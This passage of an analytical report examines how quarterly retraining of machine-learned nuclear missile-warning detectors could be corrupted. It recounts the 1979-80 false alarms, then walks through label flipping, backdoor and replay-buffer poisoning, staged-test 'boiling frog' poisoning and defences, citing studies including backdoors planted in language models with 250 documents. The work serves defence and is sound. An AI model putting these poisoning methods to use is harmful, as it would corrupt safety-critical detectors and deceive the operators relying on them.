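# How retraining and updates can compromise machine-learned nuclear warning detectors

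## How a fielded warning detector is changed

A nuclear early-warning system detects missile launches, works out where the missiles are heading and reports this to the people who would decide on a response. Older warning software identifies launches using rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned detector classifies sensor data as launch or no launch using weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has fitted to past examples. Once in service, the detector has to be retrained repeatedly because missiles, sensors and the background behind the missiles all change. Retraining involves many people, machines and files, and anyone who can corrupt one of them may be able to change what the system reports without touching a satellite or a radar.

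### What attack warning does

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five functions of nuclear command, control and communications, taken from the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The first is detection and warning. In any response to an attack, the other four (planning, conferring with the president, relaying orders and directing the forces) depend on it.

Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a missile's rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the sequence. The satellites report shortly after launch, coastal radars detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive,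 and a submarine-launched one can take less. Most of the hardware has since been replaced, but satellites and radars still divide the work this way. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Mission Delta 4* fact sheet, its missile warning unit now operates three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar.

People assess the reports before they go any higher. In 1980, an ambiguous detection led to a missile display conference, a call among duty officers at four command posts, including that of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). NORAD's commander judged whether a threat was possible. If he thought so, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

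Little time remains at the end of this chain. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records with commentary, quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member, who put the president's time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, also from the National Security Archive, recounts that after a false alarm about a missile off the coast of Oregon, Colonel William Odom of the White House staff wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". Operators have less time than the president, and in *Seconds Matter*, Ayre (2026) describes a present-day operations floor where timelines shrink from minutes to seconds as tracks appear on the screens.

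A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false warning) or by not reporting a real one (a missed attack). Greater sensitivity makes missed attacks less likely but false warnings more frequent, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground resemble a burning motor in the infrared. Hart and Goldwater called balancing the two "a continuing problem". They reported that in 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences on events that turned out to be neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and 78 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. Some of the routine conferences followed only a change in a sensor's position or configuration, which could produce unusual readings.

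The main protection is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and ground radars. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a false report of a missile attack. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo generated a false launch report from a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. An infrared satellite would not have detected a burning motor in either case. The check works less well against missed attacks. If the satellite system fails to report a launch, the radars should still find the missile, but minutes later in its half-hour flight.

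### Machine learning in the system today

The closest public case of a learned detector in this chain is a filter that Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System, the main American warning satellites. C4ISRNET reported that Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents each month, and that the company trained the filter on real-world data to flag tracks that do not look like missiles. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch and said the filter was scheduled to enter operational use in 2025. An 80 per cent cut would leave about 240 false alarms per launch.

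John Stengel, who directs the Northrop business behind the filter, told C4ISRNET that the operator still decides whether a doubtful track is a missile. That gives some protection, though a busy operator will presumably spend less time on a track the software has already marked as doubtful. Stengel also said the aim is for no real missile to end up among the false tracks. However, C4ISRNET's report gives no measured miss rate, and without one the 80 per cent figure means little, because a filter can always cut false tracks by discarding more tracks of every kind, including real missiles. The security of updates depends on how large the training set is, how often the company retrains, and who approves a new version, but the outlet reported none of these.

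Public statements by the heads of United States Strategic Command concern decisions more than detection. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use machine learning to speed up human decision-making. Hays quotes his pledge to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Richard Correll, has said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions and that the country is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technologies.

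Congress has written a similar principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, again as Hays quotes it, states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, but not attack warning. An officer could therefore act freely on a detector's wrong report with every listed safeguard intact. Cotton's word "informing" is broader, but it is a commander's undertaking and sets no test for a detector to pass.

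Much less is public about other nuclear states. The best-known foreign example of automation is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could start a semi-automatic nuclear strike if contact with the leadership failed and nuclear weapons were exploding. The National Security Archive cautions that only Russian declassification could show how Perimeter developed. Because Perimeter automated launch, it is poor evidence about how Russia, or anyone else, now sorts satellite data.

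### Why the detector cannot stay as it is

Drift is change over time in what the sensors detect, and it makes an unchanged detector less accurate. Some drift comes from changes in the missiles. Stengel told C4ISRNET that when countries modify their weapons or field new ones, his company has to "add them to the training scenarios". Warning systems depended on past examples even before they used machine learning. The satellites of 1980 compared each plume with plumes previously observed from Soviet missiles. Hypersonic weapons add to the problem because, as Sodders explains in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, some glide and manoeuvre after the boost phase and appear dimmer on radar.

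The sensors also change. For decades the United States relied on a few large satellites in geosynchronous orbit, and the Space Force is now adding many more in low and medium orbits. Its acquisition arm, Space Systems Command, has finished the critical design review for the first two orbital planes in the second batch of medium-orbit satellites, according to *USSF's Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*. A missile's plume looks different from a new orbit and through a new instrument, so a detector trained only on data from the older satellites has no examples of how plumes appear in the new data.

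The ground software is built for steady change too. FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system for this data, already processes data from two generations of satellites and is due by early 2027 to support the squadron that does strategic warning. "By design we should never be done," Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller told Sodders. DefenseScoop (2025) described a new delivery model meant to get the critical parts of FORGE ready on time while software development continues alongside operations. In 1985, by contrast, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found NORAD's software difficult to change because its functions were not separated. That was a fault, but it also gave intruders fewer chances to tamper with the software.

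Contractors are considering alternatives to periodic updates. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes a plan for the company's next missile interceptor to refine its guidance algorithms from flight and sensor data, a process it calls continuous learning. The same idea could easily appeal to builders of warning satellites, although an interceptor is not a warning sensor.

### One update, step by step

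Suppose the operators of an infrared detector retrain it every quarter on 1,000,000 records of events that were not launches and 2,000 records of launches, 40 of them from a new missile type. Each record is a short series of infrared readings with a label. Launches make up 0.2 per cent of the set, and the new type about one record in 25,000. A detector that missed all 40 but made no other errors would still classify 99.996 per cent of the records correctly and catch 98 per cent of the launches.

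**Collect.** The satellites send readings to ground stations, where computers store them, and an engineer chooses the records for the quarter. A fault in the sensor electronics, the people who run the archive, or the rule that selects records from it can alter the result at this point. A foreign government also has some influence, even without breaking into any system, because it decides what to launch while the satellites are observing.

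**Label.** Analysts mark each record as launch or non-launch. A million records are too many to read by eye, so the detector already in service probably labels them first, and its mistakes can carry over into its successor. Analysts, and anyone else with permission to edit the label file, can also mislabel records by mistake or on purpose. Deliberately corrupting training data, during labeling or collection, is called poisoning. In the example, changing 20 labels would turn half of the evidence about the new missile into evidence that it is harmless.

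To train the detector, a program starts from last quarter's weights or from random ones, compares the detector's answers with the labels, and adjusts the weights over many passes to reduce the errors. The engineers who choose the settings, the developers of the software libraries, and the supplier of any starting weights all affect the result. The trained weights are hard to inspect. A reviewer can find a line of hand-written code that discards a certain kind of plume, but a table of weights has no such line, so a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern) can go unnoticed.

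**Test.** Engineers run the new detector on records that they kept out of training. If they set aside a fifth of the data, they have 200,000 non-launches and 400 launches, but only 8 records of the new missile. A detector that catches only 69 per cent of such missiles would still catch all 8 about one time in twenty, since 0.69⁸ is roughly 0.05. A perfect score on the new type therefore doesn't rule out a detector that misses nearly a third of them. Whoever picks the test records or sets the pass mark has a good deal of power over which detector goes forward.

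**Package.** A tool writes the model artifact, the file or package that carries the weights, the network's structure and its settings to the operational system. One of the settings is the threshold, the score above which the detector reports a launch. If a person or program raises it, the detector becomes more likely to miss an attack, even though the weights are unchanged. Conversion tools may also round the weights to suit faster hardware, and the rounded detector then differs slightly from the one the engineers tested.

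**Deliver.** The artifact then moves from the developer's network to the military one. The second FORGE delivery uses containers, packages that bundle a program with the libraries it needs, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. Build servers, developers' accounts and transfer media can all change what arrives. Space Systems Command has stressed that its engineers built cybersecurity into FORGE from the first day. Such defences keep intruders out, but they do not stop bad weights inside an approved package.

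**Load.** Administrators install the artifact on the operational computers. They can load the wrong version, pair the right weights with another satellite's settings, or substitute a file of their own. If the detector were part of a weapon, this step would also be subject to the software rules of nuclear surety, the United States programme for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

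**Monitor.** Operators watch what the new version reports and mark the reports that prove false. Those marks become labels for the next quarter, so a bad update has some influence on the next one. Monitoring is more likely to reveal false warnings, which appear on a screen and have to be dealt with, than missed launches, which leave no entry unless a radar or another satellite happens to record them.

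### What an adversary would want

An adversary with access to any of these steps could try to cause a missed attack, a false warning, or a loss of trust in the system. To cause a missed attack, it would only need to make the detector overlook one missile type, or launches from one area, while its average scores stayed the same. A false warning makes less sense as a goal for a country that would face the retaliation, but a third party might want one, as might a government that hoped to watch how American forces react. The false report would still have to hold up when compared with radar data.

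Extra false reports can erode operators' trust in a detector even if operators correctly dismiss every one. If the invented detector has a false-warning rate of 0.1 per cent and catches 99 per cent of launches, a quarter's data of the same mix produces 1,000 false reports and 1,980 true ones, so about two reports in three are real. If the false-warning rate rises to 1 per cent and detection is unchanged, only about one in six is real, and operators may learn to expect that the next report is false too. Hart and Goldwater raised this concern about the alerts of 1980. They asked whether the controllers, who had recognised the bad data, could have handled a real attack that came just after it.

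### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, a figure the National Security Archive later published. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency airborne command post took off without him. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO traced the alarm to test data that had accidentally entered the live warning computers.

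Newspapers at the time blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. According to declassified records, however, NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers, and a simulated attack moved "inexplicably" into the regular warning display, in the words of the National Security Archive. NORAD could not determine in its own report whether a person, a computer or both had erred, and its commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the failure. Before the accident, NORAD officers had asked for a separate computer for testing but were refused for lack of funds. A separate test facility was built afterwards at a cost of $16 million.

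Separating testing from operations was the right fix for a warning system built on hand-written rules, but a learned detector can be only partly separated. Live records have to reach the training computers every quarter, and new weights have to come back, so a path between the two sides has to stay open.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and then the Pentagon's command post began to receive its own warnings. According to Kimball (2019), this was the night a White House aide called Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 2,200 incoming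 missiles. Gates's memoir had led many to place that call in November.

The fault was in a 46-cent integrated circuit in a communications device, downstream of the computers that analysed the sensor data. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing messages. On 6 June they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning went out again. GAO counted this second alarm among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, put it below that level.

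Officers at the command posts recognized within minutes that the June data were false, and Hart and Goldwater recorded their reasons. The sensors showed nothing, the missile counts followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. These clues were available because the fault was crude and occurred after the sensors. A corrupted detector would leave fewer clues because it turns raw readings into reports, its errors could look like ordinary launches or normal inactivity, and every command post that relied on the same weights would see the same thing. The radars would still provide a check, but later.

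Some doubt remained about the cause of the June alarms, even though investigators had the suspected circuit and no adversary was trying to mislead them. In July 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again.

NORAD then added programs that traced each message through its preparation, a display of outgoing warnings, and a new format for line tests that could not be mistaken for an attack. In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring. The message checks would still be useful with a learned detector because they can confirm that outgoing warnings match what the detector reported, but they cannot show that the detector was right. Its accuracy depends first on the records used to train it.

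## Poisoned records and labels in the retraining set

An adversary who can alter the stored records, the labels or the labelling tools can change a learned detector without touching its code. This adversary might be an intruder on the archive's network, a contractor who maintains the archive, or someone on the labelling team. A foreign state can influence the records by choosing what to launch, but write access gives much finer control over them.

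### How a few labels move the weights

A short formula describes the training step. Let xᵢ stand for the readings in record i and yᵢ for its label, 1 for a launch and 0 for anything else. A detector with weights w turns the readings into a score f(xᵢ; w) between 0 and 1, and a loss function ℓ converts the gap between score and label into a penalty. With n records, training minimises the average penalty:

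L(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The adversary changes the data used for retraining but not the retraining procedure. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) survey more than 100 papers on poisoning. They write the corrupted training set as D′ = D ∪ Dₚ, where D is the set of clean records and Dₚ is the set of poisoned ones. If the adversary edits existing records instead of adding new ones, each edit also removes a clean record from D.

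Twenty bad records in a million can strongly affect a detector's score for a rare class of events, even though each record makes up only 1/n of the average loss over n records. Suppose that m records look nearly identical and that k of them have launch labels. The detector has to give them all about the same score, p. Under the standard logarithmic loss, they add −k log p − (m − k) log(1 − p) to the sum. This term is smallest when p = k/m, regardless of n. A real network uses the same weights for all records, so records elsewhere in the set have some effect too. But if a rare class has distinctive readings, the labels inside the class largely decide its score.

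The quarterly update described earlier used 1,002,000 records, 40 of them launches of a new missile. If nothing else in the set resembles those 40, training on correct labels pushes their score towards 1. An adversary who relabels 20 of them as non-launches changes about 0.002 per cent of the set and lowers the score to about 0.5. If 40 real non-launches also look similar, the score starts at 40/80, or 0.5, and falls to 20/80, or 0.25. Whether the detector still reports the missile then depends on its threshold. Missing all 40 launches would barely change its overall accuracy.

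The false labels can spoil the test as well. If the adversary falsifies the labels before the engineers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, about 4 of the 8 test records of the new missile will have the wrong label. A detector that catches all 8 then appears to give 4 false warnings, and a detector that misses all 8 appears to miss only 4. Both appear to make four errors, so the engineers cannot tell from these records which detector is better.

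### What the adversary wants the detector to get wrong

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning by the adversary's aim. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate on inputs of every kind. Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs, such as launches of one missile. In backdoor poisoning, the adversary adds records that contain a trigger and gives them a label it has chosen. The trained detector later gives that label to any input that contains the trigger.

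Indiscriminate poisoning is the easiest of these to notice. According to NIST (2025), the American standards institute, it does so much damage that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. Engineers would presumably reject the update and keep the old version in service. That might help an adversary with a new missile, because the old version was trained without any data on it.

Label flipping means changing the labels but not the readings. According to NIST, an adversary may have to corrupt a large share of the data to ruin a whole detector this way, but a few wrongly labelled records can be enough for a narrow target. In clean-label poisoning, the adversary controls the readings and somebody else labels them honestly. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software supplies the labels. In a warning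 archive, someone with write access could make small changes to the stored readings of harmless events. The labels would still be correct, so reviewing them would not reveal the changes.

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. The best-known early backdoor is BadNets (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed-limit signs. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning the huge data sets collected from the web was practical, and estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, convert that figure to about 0.27 per cent of a typical training set for language models.

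### Corrupting the examples that a detector keeps

A neural network that trains only on new data tends to forget what it learned from old data, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can prevent this by keeping a small sample of old records, called a replay buffer, and mixing it into every update. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an adversary can write to that buffer.

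Their detector sorts network traffic into benign connections and seven kinds of attack. This is a fairly close civilian parallel to missile warning, because most of the data is harmless, some hostile classes are very rare, and the detector needs frequent updating. The public data set held 1,138,612 connection records. About 77 per cent were benign, and the smallest attack class had only 11 records. The detector learned the eight classes in four stages of two, with benign traffic appearing only in the first. The buffer kept 1, 5 or 10 per cent of each class's training records. The detector's final accuracy was 0.9995 with a clean buffer and 0.0052 with no buffer.

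In the first attack, the adversary could change the stored records but not access the weights. It gave every record in the buffer a random wrong label. In the second, it altered packet timings in some stored records to create a trigger and labelled those records benign.

| Share of each class kept in the buffer | Accuracy after label flipping | Accuracy after backdoor | Macro-F1 after backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
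| Clean run | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9957 |
| 1% | 0.0053 | 0.9992 | 0.9679 |
| 5% | 0.0052 | 0.9982 | 0.9047 |
| 10% | 0.0052 | 0.9776 | 0.8933 |

The 1 per cent is the size of the buffer, and the adversary flipped all of the labels in it. The resulting score of 0.0053 is almost identical to the score with no buffer. The two classes in the last stage make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, or 0.0052, so a detector that recognised only those two would score about the same. The attack seems to have cancelled the benefit of the buffer, so the detector forgot the earlier classes as it would have without one.

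Overall accuracy might fall less in service, because harmless data arrives every quarter. When Ariffin and colleagues included benign traffic at every stage, the detector without a buffer finished with a score of 0.7707, nearly all of it from benign traffic. It had still forgotten most of the earlier attacks. The researchers did not test either poisoning attack under these conditions.

The backdoor is more worrying for a warning system because it hardly changed the detector's accuracy. In six of nine measurements, between 95 and 100 per cent of the attack records containing the trigger passed as benign. The other three measurements were above 100 per cent, which is impossible for a success rate, and one reached 220. Ariffin and colleagues estimated the rate by comparing the errors of the poisoned and clean detectors. This estimate is unreliable when there are few triggered records (20 in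 one case) or when the adversary targets the same class twice. The backdoor clearly worked, but its exact success rate is uncertain, and the experiment used only one data set and one random seed.

One clue was the drop in the macro-F1 score, from 0.9957 to 0.8933 with the largest buffer. Macro-F1 combines missed detections and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Engineers of a warning detector should therefore report results for each missile type separately, although with only a few test records per type, those results will fluctuate from one quarter to the next even without tampering.

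### Why the corruption lasts

A buffer persists between updates, and the training program reads it every time, so a poisoned record influences every later version until someone removes it. Restoring last quarter's weights does not fix this, because the next retraining will use the same buffer. But Ariffin and colleagues did not measure how long the effects of a single intrusion would last, since their adversary corrupted the buffer again after each stage.

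A backdoor may weaken once the poisoned records leave the training data. According to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024), existing backdoors lost their effect as a network learned from new data, although two designed to persist survived. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in a language model, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. This weakening offers little protection if the bad records are still in the buffer, because each quarterly retraining would renew the backdoor.

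A small buffer also holds too few examples of a rare class. If the archive has 40 launches of a missile, a buffer that keeps 1 per cent of them has less than one record, and one that keeps 10 per cent has four. Anyone who could edit those four would control everything that later versions relearned about the missile. Operators may be able to avoid this by retraining on the whole archive each time, since a few million short records are not many by current standards. A corrupted record would still remain in the archive until someone found it, as it would in the buffer, but the retraining set would include all 40 launches.

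Some experimental evidence supports training on everything at once. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) gave an adversary access to a single batch of training images but not to the network. The adversary applied ordinary distortions such as blur and left the labels correct. This did not harm performance on the other classes when the network trained on all batches together. When the network learned the batches one after another, with no stored examples, the poisoned batch harmed performance on both earlier and later classes.

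*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes "learning blockers", poisoned records that make a network worse at learning from future data. This damage matters for a detector that has to keep up with new missiles. Tests on the current version are unlikely to reveal the poisoned records, because the harm appears only in a later version. In more than 4,480 simulations on two small image data sets, the networks were strongly vulnerable. It is unknown whether anyone could plant such records for a missile whose plume no satellite has yet observed.

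### How many records it takes

For years researchers measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger data sets were safer. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption by training 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The larger models got proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, each with a trigger phrase just before random gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

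One hundred poisoned documents failed to install the backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The result also held when the researchers halved or doubled the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where training continues from existing weights, as it might in a quarterly update. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to install the backdoor.

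It would be wrong to apply the number 250 to an infrared detector. Language models have hundreds of millions of weights or more, and Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may partly explain why the extra clean text did not dilute the poison. A sensor detector is probably far smaller. Its inputs are noisy measurements, in which a trigger would be harder to distinguish than an odd phrase in a document. But its training program passes over each record many times, which might help the adversary. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour than printing gibberish. The number of poisoned records may well matter more than their share in a small detector too, and the k/m calculation above gives a reason to expect this.

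Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, one poisoned record is enough, with high probability, to plant a backdoor in a linear model or a simple neural network. The adversary does not need to see any of the training records, only to know general facts such as how many there are, how large the inputs can be and which training method the engineers use. The poisoned record uses a combination of input values that ordinary data barely contains. Few ordinary records affect the weights for that combination, so a single extreme record can set them while hardly changing performance on normal inputs. In tests on public data sets of spam, phishing sites and images, the backdoor worked every time with records much less extreme than the proof requires.

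However, a filter should find a record that is unlike all the others, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether one would. Software can also check a warning archive against physical limits. For example, an infrared sensor saturates at a known level, so software can reject any stored reading above it. An attacker would also have to make the trigger appear in the satellite's live readings when the missile flew, which is much harder than editing a file.

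### Filters that discard the wrong records

Engineers can try to clean the data before training. Outlier removal deletes records that look unlike the rest, on the assumption that an adversary's records stand out. But the first launches of a new missile stand out too. A filter that discarded the most unusual 0.1 per cent of the example set would remove 1,002 records, which could easily include all 40 launches, and losing those would serve the adversary's aim. Training methods that ignore the records with the largest losses have the same flaw, since a detector will at first make large errors on a missile that was absent from its earlier training data.

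Some filters compare each label with the labels of similar records. If 20 of the 40 labels are flipped, the comparison gives an even split, with no way to tell which half is wrong. If 25 are flipped, the 15 correct labels are in the minority, and a program that corrected labels by majority would flip those too. Pawlak and colleagues note that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the data is bad. That is true of the whole set in this example, but half or more of the labels are bad in the one class that matters.

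Comparison with trusted data avoids some of these problems. NIST describes an early method that excludes a record from training if adding it makes the model less accurate. For a rare class, a record's effect on accuracy is too small to measure this way. Misclassifying one more launch of the new missile in a test set of 200,400 records lowers accuracy by 0.0005 percentage points, less than the likely difference between two training runs on identical data.

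Engineers can see the effect by measuring accuracy on the new missile alone, but only if the trusted set contains enough of its launches. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than one in twenty, they would need it to catch 59 out of 59 trusted examples, and in this case only 40 launches exist. A trusted set older than the missile contains none of them. The engineers could add simulated launches, but they would then be trusting the simulator and the people who run it.

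A second labelling team is the most promising of these controls against flipped labels, but its success depends on which records it checks. A random check of 1 per cent of the records has only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of the 20 altered ones. Checking every record marked as a launch would find none of them, because the adversary has relabelled them as non-launches, of which there are a million.

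It would be better to start from an independent list of confirmed launches, based on radar tracks and other intelligence, and check that each one appears in the training set with the right label. That would immediately expose the 20 false labels, but not clean-label poisoning, because the second team would correctly label an altered record of a harmless event as harmless. To find that, someone has to compare the stored readings with an original copy that the adversary could not edit.

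The two teams also need to work separately. If both start from labels suggested by the detector already in service, they may both accept the same mistake. This is most likely with new missiles, because the old detector was trained on the fewest examples of them and honest analysts may disagree about the first few sightings.

Engineers can also train several detectors on separate parts of the data and have them vote, so that a few bad records can change only a few votes. But dividing 40 launches among many detectors leaves each with very few examples to learn from.

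### What a classified archive changes

Most published research on poisoning assumes that training data comes from places an attacker can reach, such as the public web. Satellite warning data sits on closed military networks, which keep out most potential attackers. This restricted access probably matters more than the size of the data set. Anthropic says that even before the 250-document result, attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any material into the training data, not by the number of documents they could insert.

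The remaining potential attackers are people with permission to write to the archive and intruders who have taken over their accounts. Poisoning is easier for them because so few records are needed. Altering 250 records, or 20, takes little time and leaves the size of the archive unchanged. An insider may also know which records belong to the new missile, which an attacker on the public web would have to guess.

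Secrecy also means that fewer people look at the data. Ariffin and colleagues used public traffic data and mention that other researchers have found mislabelled records in it. Outsiders can't check a classified archive this way, so errors and sabotage may both last longer there.

On the other hand, the operators of a closed archive can keep every version of every record and log who changed it. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned records first and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. The defender loses that advantage if the adversary can still edit the archive or the log during the inspection. But two analysts can compare 40 launches with the original satellite recordings in an afternoon, if the list of launches and the recordings come from a source that the archive's staff cannot change.

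## Retraining on data an adversary can produce

Comparing stored records with the original satellite recordings can expose tampering inside the archive, but it cannot reveal that a foreign government staged the event the satellite recorded. In that case the recording is genuine and the label is correct, yet training on the record may still make the next detector worse at recognising a missile.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes an attacker in this position as able to "append" to the training data but not to "write" to it, meaning that the attacker can add new records but cannot change old ones. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* gives the example of honeypots, decoy computers that collect malicious software for use in training. Warning satellites collect data in a similar way, because they record whatever other states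 launch, test or burn within view.

### What the observed state controls

A state decides which missiles to test, when, from where and on what path, but it does not choose the labels in the training data and cannot remove the records of other countries' launches. It therefore has two broad ways to mislead a detector.

An adversary could test a missile in a form that differs from the one it would use in war. Analysts would correctly label the tests as launches, and the detector would learn to recognise the test version. The adversary could also produce harmless events that resemble launches. If the training set holds 40 launches of a missile and 120 harmless events with nearly identical readings, the k/m calculation gives the missile a score of 40/160, or 0.25, even though every label is correct. But such events would be hard to arrange, because few things other than a rocket burn like a rocket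 motor while climbing through the atmosphere, and analysts would record another rocket as a launch. Unrepresentative tests are probably the more realistic worry.

Missile tests staged to mislead a detector are hard to distinguish from ordinary development. Engineers replace motors and change fuels, and a test missile may carry a lighter payload than the finished weapon or fly a steep path to avoid a neighbour's territory. These choices make test data differ from wartime data even if nobody meant to mislead a satellite. A state could deliberately produce the same readings, and an infrared sensor would not record its motive. The detector should learn the change if the missile has really changed, but not if the state staged it. An expensive test from which the missile's designers learned nothing would suggest staging, but analysts would need a source inside the programme to identify one.

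Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, argues that an attacker does not have to breach a classified system if it can place corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. The memorandum's four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION data set, a Russian-linked influence network called Pravda, and a study that corrupted medical data on the drug warfarin. None of them involves a warning sensor. They are evidence that the general method works, but not that any state has shaped its missile tests to mislead a detector. The absence of such an example is also weak evidence that no state has done this, because a government that had would hide it, and one that had caught another doing it would probably keep quiet.

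### Gradual poisoning

An adversary that suddenly changed its tests would attract attention, so it might change them slowly. Many detectors learn what normal data looks like and flag anything too far from it. Engineers often remove the flagged records before retraining to try to keep the data clean. An adversary can exploit this by producing records that fall just short of being flagged. The next version learns from them and accepts records slightly further from the original data. After several updates, the detector accepts records that the first version would have flagged.

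In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested this on a detector that looked for unusual traffic volumes in Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. Four patterns described normal traffic well, and the detector raised an alarm when too much of the traffic at some moment did not fit them. Its operators retrained it every week on the previous week's data, after removing whatever it had flagged.

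The adversary wanted to flood one route through the network without setting off the alarm. It could add traffic but could not delay or delete existing traffic. In the weeks before the attack, it sent extra traffic, called chaff, along that route. The chaff made traffic there more variable, so the retrained detector classified large swings on the route as normal.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports that in the same experiments, with clean data, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of attacks. When the adversary knew only the traffic on the link it controlled, one week of chaff that raised average traffic by 10 per cent increased the miss rate to 28 per cent. Smaller additions also worked when the adversary spread the chaff over several weeks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008)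 found that raising traffic volume by 5 per cent a week for three weeks gave the adversary a 50 per cent chance of evading detection. The researchers named this gradual method "Boiling Frog" poisoning.

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a defence. Ordinary principal component analysis finds patterns with high variance, but a few extreme values can inflate the variance. Their 2009 detector used a measure of spread based on the median, which extreme values hardly affect. They reported that it performed about as well as the original on clean data and much better on poisoned data.

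Poisoning a missile-warning detector would be slower than in the network experiment, but using the median would offer less protection. The network's adversary could add chaff traffic to every five-minute measurement, whereas a state flies a given missile only occasionally, and three quarterly updates take nine months instead of three weeks. The median is a good defence only while most of the data is free of manipulation, and a state that produces every flight of a missile can shape the median flight as easily as the average one.

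### How far a given share of the data can move a detector

Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an adversary could move a very simple detector. A centroid detector averages its n training records to find a centre, c, and flags any new record x that lies further from the centre than a fixed radius r:

c = (1/n) × Σ xᵢ, with an alarm if ‖x − c‖ > r

The adversary's best attack is to place each new record at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the reading the adversary eventually wants accepted. The measure of success, D, is the distance the centre has moved along that line, divided by the region's radius, r.

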